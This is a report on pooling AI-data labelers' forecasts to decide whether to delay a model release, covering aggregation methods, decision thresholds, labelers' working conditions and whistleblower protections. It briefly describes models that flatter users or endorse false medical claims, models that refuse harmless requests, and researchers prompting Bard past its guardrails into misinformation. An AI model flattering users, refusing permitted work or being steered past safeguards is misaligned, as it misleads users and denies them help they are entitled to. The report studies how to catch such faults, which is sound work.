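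Rules and enforcement are getting stricter. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reported that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first quarter of 2026. Kalshi later began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify their employment, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*. Several bills in Congress to restrict insider trading had not passed by then. In November the CFTC completed a rule that will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

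Employment checks may still miss labelers, because they usually work for a contractor rather than the AI company. Many company policies may not mention these bets either. Experts cited in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (Parisi, 2026) advise employers to write policies and train their staff. An AI company that runs an internal market has an extra reason to do so, because the market price is itself valuable information. If labelers saw the price of "failure" rise from 10% to 60% the week before a launch, some could bet on Polymarket that the release would be late.

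## Combining the forecasts and deciding whether to release

A survey gives the company a separate forecast from each labeler, whereas a prediction market produces a single price. The company has to combine the survey forecasts into one number and decide how high that number must be before it delays a release. Most of the evidence on combining forecasts comes from tournaments in which volunteers predicted political events. Deciding whether to release is mostly arithmetic, but the company first has to estimate how bad a failure would be compared with a delay.

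### Ways of pooling

Suppose five labelers put the chance that the new version will fail the flattery audit at 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 60%, and the base rate is 10%. The table shows the results of combining these forecasts with five common methods. Two of the methods use odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25.

| Method | Pooled forecast | When it makes sense |
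|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | Some labelers may have misread the question or answered carelessly |
| Average of the log-odds | 14% | Labelers have seen much the same evidence |
| Mean | 19% | One labeler is right, but nobody knows which |
| Mean, counting the 60% forecast twice | 26% | The worried labeler has the best record |
| Multiplying the odds | 41% | Each labeler has seen separate evidence |

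A company that delays releases when the forecast risk of failure is above 20% would go ahead under the first three methods and wait under the other two. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right rule depends on what the forecasts represent and how their sources are related. Multiplying the odds is correct only if all the labelers started from the same base rate and their evidence is independent given the outcome. The company must also remove the base rate from all but one of the forecasts to avoid counting it five times.

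Averaging the log-odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. If the labeler who said 5% had typed 0.01% instead, the pooled forecast would have dropped from 14% to about 4%. A company that uses this method should limit answers to a range such as 1% to 99%.

Researchers disagree about which simple method is most accurate. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) pooled the first 30 forecasts on questions from Mellers and Tetlock's tournament on world politics, and found that the median was generally more accurate than the mean. In *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared 21 methods, though they could test only some on all three datasets. The median and the plain mean were among the worst, but the differences were small. On one dataset, all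 the methods they tested had Brier scores between 0.09 and 0.10.

Choosing the right people seems to matter more. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared 139 forecasters who had finished in the top 2% of an earlier season with 430 others. A simple mean of the top group's forecasts had a 15% lower Brier score than the larger group's forecasts combined by an algorithm that weighted and adjusted them. Karvetski and colleagues got their clearest gains by keeping only the forecasters with the best records or the best-reasoned explanations.

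The algorithm that Atanasov and colleagues used gave the most accurate forecaster 13 to 16 times the weight of a middling one. Those forecasters had answered many questions, but a labeler who joined last month may have completed only four weekly audit exercises. With such short records, differences in weight that large would mostly reflect luck. The company could start with equal weights and let them diverge slowly as labelers complete more exercises.

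A private survey isn't automatically as accurate as a prediction market. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that market prices were more accurate than a simple mean of surveyed forecasts over two seasons of a forecasting tournament. Surveys of teams beat the market only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters and corrected the pooled probabilities.

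### Pushing the forecast toward the extremes

One common correction is to move the pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100%, which researchers call extremizing. Each labeler may be cautious because she knows she has seen only part of the evidence. If several labelers have each seen a different part, together they have reason to be more confident than any one of them. Atanasov and colleagues used this formula, in which *p* is the pooled forecast and *a* is a number above 1:

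extremized forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

They set *a* at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for top forecasters, based on earlier seasons. The method that did best for Hanea and colleagues was also a form of extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives a mathematical argument that when forecasters have different information, a small push toward the extremes is more likely to help than to harm.

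For rare failures, however, this formula moves the forecast in the wrong direction. If the pooled forecast is 25% and the base rate is 10%, the labelers are warning that this version is riskier than most. But because 25% is below 50%, the formula lowers it to 16% when *a* is 1.5. Hanea and colleagues point out that extremizing works when the average forecast is usually on the correct side of 50%, as it was for more than 84% of the questions in their data. Forecasts of rare failures could meet that condition almost every time, and extremizing could still weaken the few warnings that matter.

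Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, instead move the average away from the base rate. For a large group, they multiply the distance between the two by about 1.7, which would raise the 25% forecast to 36%. Their proof assumes that each additional forecaster adds less information than the one before. They also show that if all the forecasters have the same information, it is best not to move the average. Labelers at one company may have nearly the same information, so the company should not adjust the pooled forecast until it has enough results to show that a correction helps.

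### How many opinions 200 labelers hold

Errors that labelers share don't cancel out in an average, so hiring more labelers may not help much. The effective number of labelers is the number of fully independent people whose average would be about as reliable:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of labelers and *r* is the average correlation between two labelers' errors. With 200 labelers and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.2), or about 5.

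| Correlation between errors | 20 labelers | 200 labelers | 2,000 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2 between labelers, the first 20 provide most of the benefit, and another 1,980 add the equivalent of less than one independent opinion. Reducing the correlation to 0.05 would help far more than hiring those additional labelers.

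Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for labelers' forecasts, so 0.2 is only an assumption. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) found correlations of 0.07 to 0.18 among people who guessed the dates of historical events under the same instructions. The company could estimate its own figure from the weekly audit exercises by checking how often the same labelers are wrong in the same direction.

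AI models that judge text share more of their errors than human labelers do, so a company can't easily solve the problem of shared errors by adding models to the panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine AI judges, which made the nine about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one.

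More accurate judges can still make the same mistakes as one another. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested how well language models inferred what their teammates were like. The error rate fell from 32% for the weakest model to 11% for the strongest, but the chance that three copies of a model would all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. People showed a milder version of this pattern. A company that keeps only its most accurate labelers may therefore gain less protection than it would expect from their individual scores.

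Labelers are likely to make the same errors because they work from the same instructions, read the same answers and hear from the same managers. Arbuzov (2026) calculates in *Decision System Engineering* that 12 judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. The 12 judges' random errors still average out, so the panel becomes more consistent, and a manager could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy even though the panel is almost as biased as one member.

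Deliberately varying how people make their judgments can help. Keck and Tang told some people to rely on intuition, with seven seconds per question, and others to reason carefully, with no time limit. In groups of 20, the average error in dating historical events was 63 years for groups that included both kinds of people, compared with 88 for intuitive groups and 92 for analytical ones. The correlation between an intuitive and an analytical person's errors was about zero. Mixed groups also did better at forecasting World Cup soccer matches.

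A company could make its labelers' forecasts more independent by asking half the labelers for a quick first impression and the other half for a considered forecast. It could also give each labeler a different sample of the model's answers and recruit from more than one contractor. These steps won't make the forecasts fully independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the errors of AI judges from different model families still correlated at 0.34, compared with 0.53 for judges from the same family.

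### When a few labelers raise a specific alarm

Even a well-chosen average can hide an important warning. Suppose 190 labelers put the risk of failure at 8%, but ten who rated health conversations put it at 70% because the model kept agreeing with false medical claims. The mean is 11% and the median is 8%. A manager who sees only the pooled forecast will think nothing unusual has happened, although the ten may be the only people who have seen the problem.

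Some unusual forecasts are mistakes, and managers can't tell which from the numbers alone. Hanea and colleagues suggest that people who keep an unusual forecast after a discussion may have good reasons for it. Managers should read those reasons, but they shouldn't trust an explanation more because it is long. Karvetski and colleagues found that people rated longer explanations higher, even though length had almost nothing to do with accuracy. An explanation that quotes one answer in which the model endorses a dangerous claim may be more useful than a page of argument.

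To keep such warnings visible, the company could report the pooled forecast alongside the full spread of forecasts, the average for each subject area, and every fault that at least three labelers named independently. Any of these faults could trigger a test, whatever the average is.

Requiring labelers to name the same fault reduces false alarms. Suppose each of the 200 labelers has a 1% chance of raising a baseless concern. Three or more will do so about a third of the time, but if their concerns are spread evenly over ten possible faults, three or more will name the same fault only about 1% of the time. The requirement works only if labelers report separately, because a rumor in a group chat could easily produce three matching reports.

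### From a warning to a probability

Labelers may be good at telling risky versions from safe ones but bad at estimating how large the risk is. In that case, the company can treat a pooled forecast above a preset threshold as a warning, and check past releases to see how often such warnings were followed by failures.

Suppose warnings came before 60% of failures and 15% of successes. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 15, or 4. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. The same calculation in counts, for 100 releases, looks like this:

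| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| No warning | 4 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Of the 19.5 releases with a warning, 6 failed (31%). Of the 80.5 without one, 4 failed (5%). Since 10% of all releases failed, a warning roughly triples the estimated risk, but the release will still probably succeed. The absence of a warning halves the estimated risk but doesn't eliminate it.

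If labelers turn out to be well calibrated, the company can use their pooled forecast directly. It shouldn't also multiply the forecast's odds by the likelihood ratio, because labelers trained to start from the base rate have already adjusted that rate for what they saw.

A likelihood ratio of 4 would also be very uncertain. If a company had seen warnings before three of five failures and six of 40 successes, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.4 to 11. With a base rate of 10%, the risk after a warning would then be between 14% and 55%. A company making five major updates a year would need nine years to collect even that much evidence.

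### When to delay a release

Suppose a delay costs 1 and always averts the failure, which would cost 5. If *p* is the chance of failure, releasing the model costs 5*p* on average, so the company should delay when *p* is above 20%. After a warning, the risk is 31% and a release would cost 1.54 on average, so a delay is cheaper. Without a warning, the risk is 5% and a release would cost only 0.25.

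A delay may not avert the failure. Engineers might not find the fault, or the older version that users keep in the meantime might have it too. If a delay averts only some failures, the rule becomes:

delay if p > cost of delay / (cost of failure × share of failures averted)

The table gives the threshold for different costs.

| Cost of failure, if a delay costs 1 | Delay always averts it | Averts it three times in four | Averts it half the time |
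|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | Never delay |
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 20 | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.3% | 2% |

With a 31% risk and a failure that costs 5, the company should delay if delaying would prevent the failure three times in four, but not if it would do so only half the time. It should ask what its engineers would do with the extra weeks before it argues about whether the risk is 28% or 34%.

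The costs also determine whether the forecasts are useful. In this example, the risk of failure is 31% with a warning and 5% without one. If a delay always prevents the failure, the forecasts can change the decision only when a failure costs between about 3 and 20 times as much as a delay. If a failure costs less than that, the company should release the model despite a warning. If it costs more, even a version without a warning is too risky, and the company needs better tests or a different release process.

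Before managers see the forecasts, they should agree on how much harm a failure would do and how much a delay would do. Otherwise, someone who is eager to launch may look at the 31% and decide that delays are more harmful than everybody thought. Managers should count harm to users even when a failure loses the company no money.

### Responses short of a delay

A company can act on a warning without stopping the launch, much as a hospital can act on a nurse's concern without moving the patient to intensive care. At the Mayo Clinic, Romero-Brufau and colleagues recorded 1,314 calls from nurses to a clinician about a patient, 686 bedside visits, and far fewer transfers to intensive care.

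The first response to a specific warning about an AI model should usually be a targeted evaluation. If labelers are worried about flattery in health conversations, engineers can test the model on several hundred false medical claims. Such a test might cost a tenth as much as a delay, catch 80% of the versions that would fail, and wrongly flag 10% of those that wouldn't. If the risk of failure starts at 31%, a bad result raises it to 78% and a good one lowers it to 9%. Delaying only after a bad result would then cost the company, on average, 0.72 times as much as a delay, including the test, compared with 1 for always delaying and 1.54 for always releasing.

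A smaller rollout limits the damage while the company learns more. If harm is proportional to the number of users, releasing the model to 5% of them reduces the harm of a failure from 5 to 0.25. The company must still audit those users' conversations rather than rely on their clicks. Volunteers for a trial may also be unlike the people most at risk, since people who enjoy testing new models probably differ from lonely or distressed users.

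A response that takes even less work is to require a named person to answer the concern in writing before the launch. That person should state what they checked, what they found and why they think the release should go ahead. This takes an hour or two and makes a concern raised in a chat channel less likely to be lost before the formal review. It also gives the company a dated record to compare with what happens later.

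### When users like the new version

The hardest decisions come when labelers warn of a fault but an A/B test looks good. OpenAI faced a similar conflict with GPT-4o in April 2025. A company can treat the A/B result as further evidence with its own likelihood ratio. A good result is more reassuring if the test could have detected the fault.

Flattery is hard to detect with A/B tests. Suppose users respond well to 90% of the versions that later pass the audit and 80% of those that fail it. A good A/B result would then lower the risk after a warning only from 31% to 28%, still above the 20% threshold. Now suppose the labelers had instead warned that the model refuses harmless requests, which annoys users immediately. If only 20% of the versions with that fault did well in A/B tests, a good result would lower the risk to 9%, and the company could reasonably release the model.

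These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the labelers' errors are unrelated to the A/B test's errors. But the calculation shows why a company shouldn't always trust one over the other. Labelers can be wrong, for instance if they dislike an informal style that users sensibly prefer. Before each launch, the company could write down which faults each measurement can detect, so that nobody uses a good A/B result to dismiss a concern the test couldn't have checked.

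### Too many false alarms

People who receive many false alarms may stop paying attention to alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In the example of 100 releases, more than two thirds of the warnings came before releases that succeeded. If the base rate were 1% instead of 10%, there would be about 25 false warnings for every correct one, and managers might well ignore the correct one after seeing so many false ones.

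Asking about more faults makes a false warning more likely. If the company asks about ten unrelated faults and each question has a 15% chance of producing a false warning, a version with none of them will set off at least one warning 80% of the time. Reducing the chance to 2% per question would lower that figure to 18%, but the company would have to raise the threshold for warnings and would miss more real failures.

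A targeted evaluation is a better compromise. With the test described above, the company would evaluate all 19 or 20 releases that had a warning but delay only about six of them. Needless delays would fall from 13.5 to between one and two per 100 releases, but the company would miss about one more failure. Engineers would still spend time on false warnings, but managers would hear mainly about warnings that a test had confirmed.

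## Getting candid answers from contract workers

Even a well-pooled forecast is of little use if labelers don't say what they believe. A labeler who fears losing her project may say a new version looks fine, and one who is angry about her pay may say it will certainly fail. No published study appears to measure how often labelers do either. The evidence consists of journalists' interviews, union statements and a few public disputes, most of them about Google's products. Two of the best-known disputes concerned Bard, the chatbot Google released in March 2023 and later replaced with Gemini.

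### Employees' warnings about Bard

Shortly before releasing Bard, Google asked its employees (about 80,000 of them, according to Futurism) to try it. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal, later drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted a note asking Google not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

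In March, members of the team that checked products against Google's AI principles wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, the company's AI governance lead, overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior product, research and business leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

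Other employees believed that Google had checked Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. Bard may have been safer than its competitors even if it often made things up. Outsiders don't know how many testers thought Bard was ready, because the report quotes only a few of them.

The warnings about accuracy held up. In April, *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (Prakash, 2023) reported that a research group had got Bard to produce misinformation on eight of ten topics. The group was not using Bard in an ordinary way, but in July the head of Google's UK business said that people could not trust it for accurate information (Prakash, *Google U.K. boss says you can't trust its chatbot Bard*, 2023).

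The more alarming predictions are harder to judge. No documented case appears to link Bard's advice to a plane crash or a diving accident. Google did not withdraw the chatbot, and by May had opened it to 180 countries and territories. An employee who had forecast both frequent factual errors and a withdrawal within 60 days would have been right only about the errors.

### A rater's letter to Congress

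Ed Stackhouse rated Bard's answers for Appen, a Google contractor. In May 2023 he wrote to a US Senate hearing on AI that the speed at which raters had to work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous", according to *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023). Alba's employer, Bloomberg, obtained documents that included deadlines as short as three minutes. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (Stackhouse, 2023), he later said that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten to verify. He feared that AI would give people incorrect medical advice, change historical facts and misrepresent political candidates' views.

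On May 31, Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters, citing "business conditions". This surprised the raters because the company had just offered them bonuses to work longer hours. According to Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), the union filed charges on June 14 with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes. Nine days later, Appen told the six they would get their jobs back with back pay, as the union announced in *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023).

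Appen did not answer Alba's questions. Google said it did not employ the raters and that the dispute was between them and Appen. Because Appen reversed the dismissals so quickly, it remains unclear whether the letter caused them. Other raters who saw a colleague lose his job within weeks of writing to Congress could still conclude that speaking out might put their own jobs at risk. Stackhouse said after his return that "the threat of termination is always there".

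Bard was already public when Stackhouse wrote, so his letter partly described the present. The UK head's remark two months later supports Stackhouse's concern about accuracy, but nobody has shown that short deadlines caused Bard's errors. Google told Alba that the ratings did not directly affect Bard's output, and that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been assigned to judge tone or presentation instead. Stackhouse's most serious prediction, that bad medical advice would harm people, has not been clearly confirmed for Bard.

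### Conditions that discourage candor

The best-documented working conditions in 2025 were those at Google's contractor GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. Workers told the Guardian, in an investigation that Casilli reprinted, that pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for the more expert "super raters". GlobalLogic had almost 2,000 super raters at its peak. After layoffs that began in early 2025, about 1,500 raters of both kinds remained.

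Some raters had begun organizing with the Alphabet Workers Union by early 2024. HR Grapevine (2025) reported workers' allegations that GlobalLogic responded by banning the use of internal social channels, which remote workers had relied on for company. In February 2025, GlobalLogic dismissed Ricardo Levario, an organizer who had continued to use the channels. He claims the dismissal came days after he filed a whistleblower complaint. That month, Eidelson (2025) reported on a complaint that Hitachi had illegally stopped raters from discussing their pay. The Nation (2025) noted that the workers had little legal recourse because the Trump administration had incapacitated the labor board. In April the workers published a letter demanding better pay.

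Labelers have less reason to hide their opinions if they can contest a dismissal. Higher pay doesn't necessarily make their work more secure. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, spoke to four people who had trained AI for Uber. They earned more per hour than in similar jobs, but contractors also described chaotic schedules and dismissals they found hard to understand. Conditions can improve, though. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, gave Appen only 4 points out of 10 but credited it with 15 changes, including a clearer appeals process.

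#### Contractors and confidentiality

Labelers often have no direct way to warn the company that builds the model. The raters Alba interviewed could reach Google only through a comment box on each task, so someone who sensed a problem across hundreds of answers had no obvious place to report it. If the AI company surveys labelers through the contractor, they have to criticize a client's product in front of the firm that wants to keep that client.

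That firm can lose the client at any time. In January 2024, Google told Appen it would end all their contracts in March, affecting at least 2,000 workers, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024). Google said it wanted to make its supplier operations more efficient, as International Business Times UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development* reported. No public evidence shows that the earlier dispute influenced the decision, but a firm in this position has a reason to discourage its workers from reporting bad news.

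Confidentiality agreements also discourage labelers from answering. The union said Appen's raters were under pressure not to speak even to Google workers outside their own team. A labeler who has signed such an agreement may not know whether she can answer a survey about an unreleased model, and the safest choice is to ignore it.

#### Time limits and consensus meetings

A GlobalLogic rater said her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, although she had to read, check and rate about 500 words or more. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who worked on a shopping product, said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Stackhouse claimed that an automated system could lock slow raters out of their accounts, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. Google disputed that AI automatically flagged raters who exceeded their time targets. Whoever is right, a labeler who believes that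 working slowly could get them locked out is unlikely to spend ten minutes thinking about a forecast.

Raters also learn to give the answers that others expect. One told the Guardian that when two raters met to settle a disagreement, the more domineering one bullied the other into changing the rating. In its guidelines for Bard, Google gave an example answer about Michael Jackson that misdated the film *Moonwalker* by five years, and told raters to treat the error as minor. That may have been sensible for the task, but people who follow such rules all day could easily apply them when forecasting how many false statements an audit will find.

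#### The rule against skipping prompts

Gemini's raters could once skip prompts that required expertise they didn't have. In December 2024, Google told GlobalLogic to end this, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which describes internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. Raters instead had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One rater asked whether skipping wasn't meant to pass the task to someone better.

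Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters would judge only what they understood.

This is a reasonable defense if the company keeps the different kinds of feedback apart. Suppose five people rate an answer about a medicine, and the only pharmacist among them fails it because the dose is wrong. If the other four pass it because it is clear and well organized, the 4–1 vote hides a serious error. To forecast medical errors, the company could ask only labelers who seldom had to add a note about missing knowledge. But labelers under time pressure may skip the notes, and some won't want to admit that they don't understand a task.

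#### Labelers who use AI

Labelers may also have a chatbot do their work. There is little evidence on how common this is. David Meyer (2023), in *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*, cited a Fortune colleague's observation that many contractors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had started doing so. He gave no percentage, and the specialists AI companies hire in 2026 may behave differently.

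Labelers who copy their forecasts from a chatbot would do more harm to a survey than a few careless answers, because everyone who asks the same chatbot is likely to get a similar number. Suppose 30 of 100 labelers copy a chatbot's estimate of 5%, while the other 70 give an average of 25% based on what they have seen. The mean falls to 19%. The 30 would also appear to have reached the same estimate independently.

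### How the answers go wrong

When the labelers who don't answer are more worried than those who do, the average risk estimate comes out too low. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers reply and put the risk of failure at 12% on average, while the other 40 would have said 35%. The average for all 100 would have been 21%. A company that delays releases when the average is above 20% would release this model, though it would have delayed if everyone had answered.

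Labelers who give the answer they think the company expects are harder to notice than those who don't answer, because the company still receives a full set of forecasts. To measure the problem, it could randomly assign half the labelers to answer anonymously and half under their names. With 50 people in each group and a typical spread of 15 points between individual forecasts, an average forecast of 17% in the anonymous group and 9% in the named group would be unlikely to arise by chance. Fear of being identified would be the most plausible explanation for the difference.

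**Protest** pushes the forecast up. Suppose 100 labelers all believe that the risk of false medical claims is 10%, but 20 of them write 90% because the contractor has cut their pay. The mean rises from 10% to 26%. The median stays at 10%, but it would also stay there if those 20 had seen a real fault. To help distinguish protest from a real fault, the company might also ask about a failure that testing has shown to be rare, such as answering in the wrong language. Someone who answers 90% to both questions is probably protesting, whereas someone who gives a high number only for false medical claims may have seen some.

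A complaint about working conditions can also be a sincere forecast. Stackhouse argued that rushed ratings would produce a bad product, which is plausible. A company that discarded the forecasts of everyone who complained about deadlines could miss warnings from workers who understood the problem well.

Labelers may be able to prolong a project by exaggerating risks. Four more weeks of full-time work at $21 an hour pays $3,360. Under a quadratic scoring rule with a top payment of $100, a labeler who believes the risk is 10% but reports 40% loses only $9 on average. If the higher number raises her chance of getting the extra work by one percentage point, she gains almost $34 in expected wages.

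A labeler who exaggerates her forecast by 30 points moves the mean of 100 forecasts by only 0.3 points, so she may not think it worth the trouble. She has more reason to exaggerate if the company orders more testing whenever three labelers name the same fault, because three friends could arrange that in a group chat. Other labelers may want to understate the risk if they expect their project to end when a release is delayed.

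### Remedies and their costs

The remedies below follow from these conditions and incentives, not from trials with labelers.

| Problem | Main remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Paid time and a reply to every serious concern | Wages, and hours of engineers' time |
| Agreement with the expected answer | An independent collector and pseudonyms | A fee, legal work and less detail about each warning |
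| Protest about pay | A separate channel for complaints about working conditions | Somebody has to deal with the complaints |
| Exaggeration to prolong a project | Fees and future work that don't depend on the forecast | Paying for some work the company no longer needs |
| Answers copied from a chatbot | A request for one example from the labeler's own work | A few more minutes per person |

#### An independent collector

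An independent collector, such as a university or a survey firm, would receive the forecasts and withhold labelers' names from both the AI company and the contractor. The AI company would have to state in writing that answering the survey does not breach any confidentiality agreement, and trust an outsider with information about an unreleased model. The collector should not show labelers the pooled forecast before the release, partly because some might use it to bet in public markets.

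Koivula and Koch describe Psst, a service for whistleblowers where people can deposit encrypted information and ask to be contacted only if others raise similar concerns. A collector could use the same method to tell a worried labeler that two colleagues have named the same fault. Koch's organization, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, lets insiders put questions to experts anonymously without disclosing confidential information. Both services show that an intermediary can handle sensitive concerns without first revealing who raised them, though neither collects forecasts.

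#### Pseudonyms that last

If labelers answered with no identification, the company could never learn whose forecasts were accurate. The collector could give each person one permanent code for all projects, such as "Labeler 4071". The company could then see that Labeler 4071 has done well in 30 audit exercises without knowing who she is. Engineers could also use the code to send her questions through the collector. The European Union's reporting tool for AI whistleblowers similarly lets anonymous users receive updates and answer questions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

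A code alone doesn't guarantee anonymity. Suppose ten health raters give an average of 20%. If one leaves and the collector then reports an average of 15% for the other nine, the company can work out that the person who left had said 65%, because 10 × 20 − 9 × 15 = 65. The collector should therefore report each group's average only once, and never report averages for very small groups.

If a labeler quotes an answer that worried her, the contractor may also be able to identify her from its records of who rated it. To protect her, the collector could describe the fault in general terms or find similar answers that other people rated. This takes time and may make the fault harder for engineers to reproduce.

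#### Pay and future work

Labelers should receive the same fee whether they forecast a 5% risk or a 95% risk. The company can still add a bonus for accuracy after the audit, using a proper scoring rule. The collector should pay both the fee and the bonus, so that the contractor can't infer a labeler's forecast from the size of the bonus.

To discourage exaggeration, the company could fix the length of each project before the survey and give any follow-up testing to different people. If it promised 200 labelers two weeks of work at $21 an hour regardless of the result, it could waste at most $336,000 in wages. The labelers who noticed a fault may be the best at finding more examples, so the company could ask a few of them to help with the testing and accept the risk of some exaggeration.

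Paying all 1,500 GlobalLogic raters for a half-hour survey would cost at most about $16,000 in wages at $21 an hour. The contractor must also leave that half hour out of its productivity figures, or raters will hurry through the survey to protect their scores.

#### Replies to serious concerns

Some Google employees who worked on ethics told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. A prompt reply is the most direct way to counter that belief. EU rules require companies with 50 or more employees to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. California's law requires monthly updates to the person who made the report, according to FindLaw. These legal minimums are too slow for labelers, who may leave within weeks.

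A company that surveys labelers before a release could also promise to answer their concerns before the release. If 200 labelers raise 30 serious concerns and each takes an engineer two hours to answer, the replies would take 60 hours, or less if several people report the same fault. The engineer doesn't have to agree with the labeler, but should explain what the company checked. Reports may then rise because labelers trust the company more rather than because the model is worse, as with reports of near misses in mines.

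### Legal protection in 2026

Employees may find it hard to prove retaliation even when the law protects them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor other employees deciding whether to speak can tell which account is right.

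Contract labelers have less protection than employees in much of the world. The table shows how the main rules would apply to them.

| Rule | Does it protect contract labelers? | What they could report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if EU law governs their work relationship | Suspected breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | In force; AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026 |
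| California's SB 53 | Generally not | Catastrophic risks and violations of the law itself | In force |
| California's general whistleblower law | Only those who are somebody's employees | Suspected violations of any law | In force |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, but perhaps not against the AI company | Violations of federal law and some serious dangers | Still a bill in August 2026 |

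#### The European Union

The European Union (2024) has the broadest rules. Its directive protects self-employed people and anyone who works under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. It would therefore cover a labeler in Ireland with an Irish contract, even if she worked for a subcontractor. It usually wouldn't cover a labeler in Kenya or Texas unless she had an EU employment contract.

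She doesn't have to prove that the company broke the law, only that she had reasonable cause to believe it had. If her employer then dismisses her, it must show that the report was not the reason. Koivula and Koch caution that some countries have implemented the directive poorly.

The EU's AI Office also accepts reports directly, through a tool that is open to contractors and allows anonymous reports (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The office now has the power to act on what it learns, because it began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

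#### California

SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who can report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law doesn't cover contractors, though those who work full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are employees. The harm must also meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophe and come from a single incident.

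California's older whistleblower law covers all industries but protects only employees, as the state's supreme court has confirmed (Borkenheim, *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*). A rater on a contractor's payroll could use the law against the contractor if she reported a suspected crime, but a freelancer could not. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers too small to deter a large AI company, although a worker who sues successfully can also receive damages.

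#### US federal proposals

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect independent contractors as well as employees when they report violations of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no confidentiality agreement could waive their rights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive agreements as a reason for the bill.

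The bill defines an employer as somebody who pays the worker, which for a labeler would normally be the labeling contractor. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that people at outside organizations that test models might therefore have no protection against the AI company. The same reasoning applies to a labeler if the AI company asks the contractor to remove her from a project. Gitau and colleagues propose widening the definition to include any organization whose written contract lets it influence the person's work.

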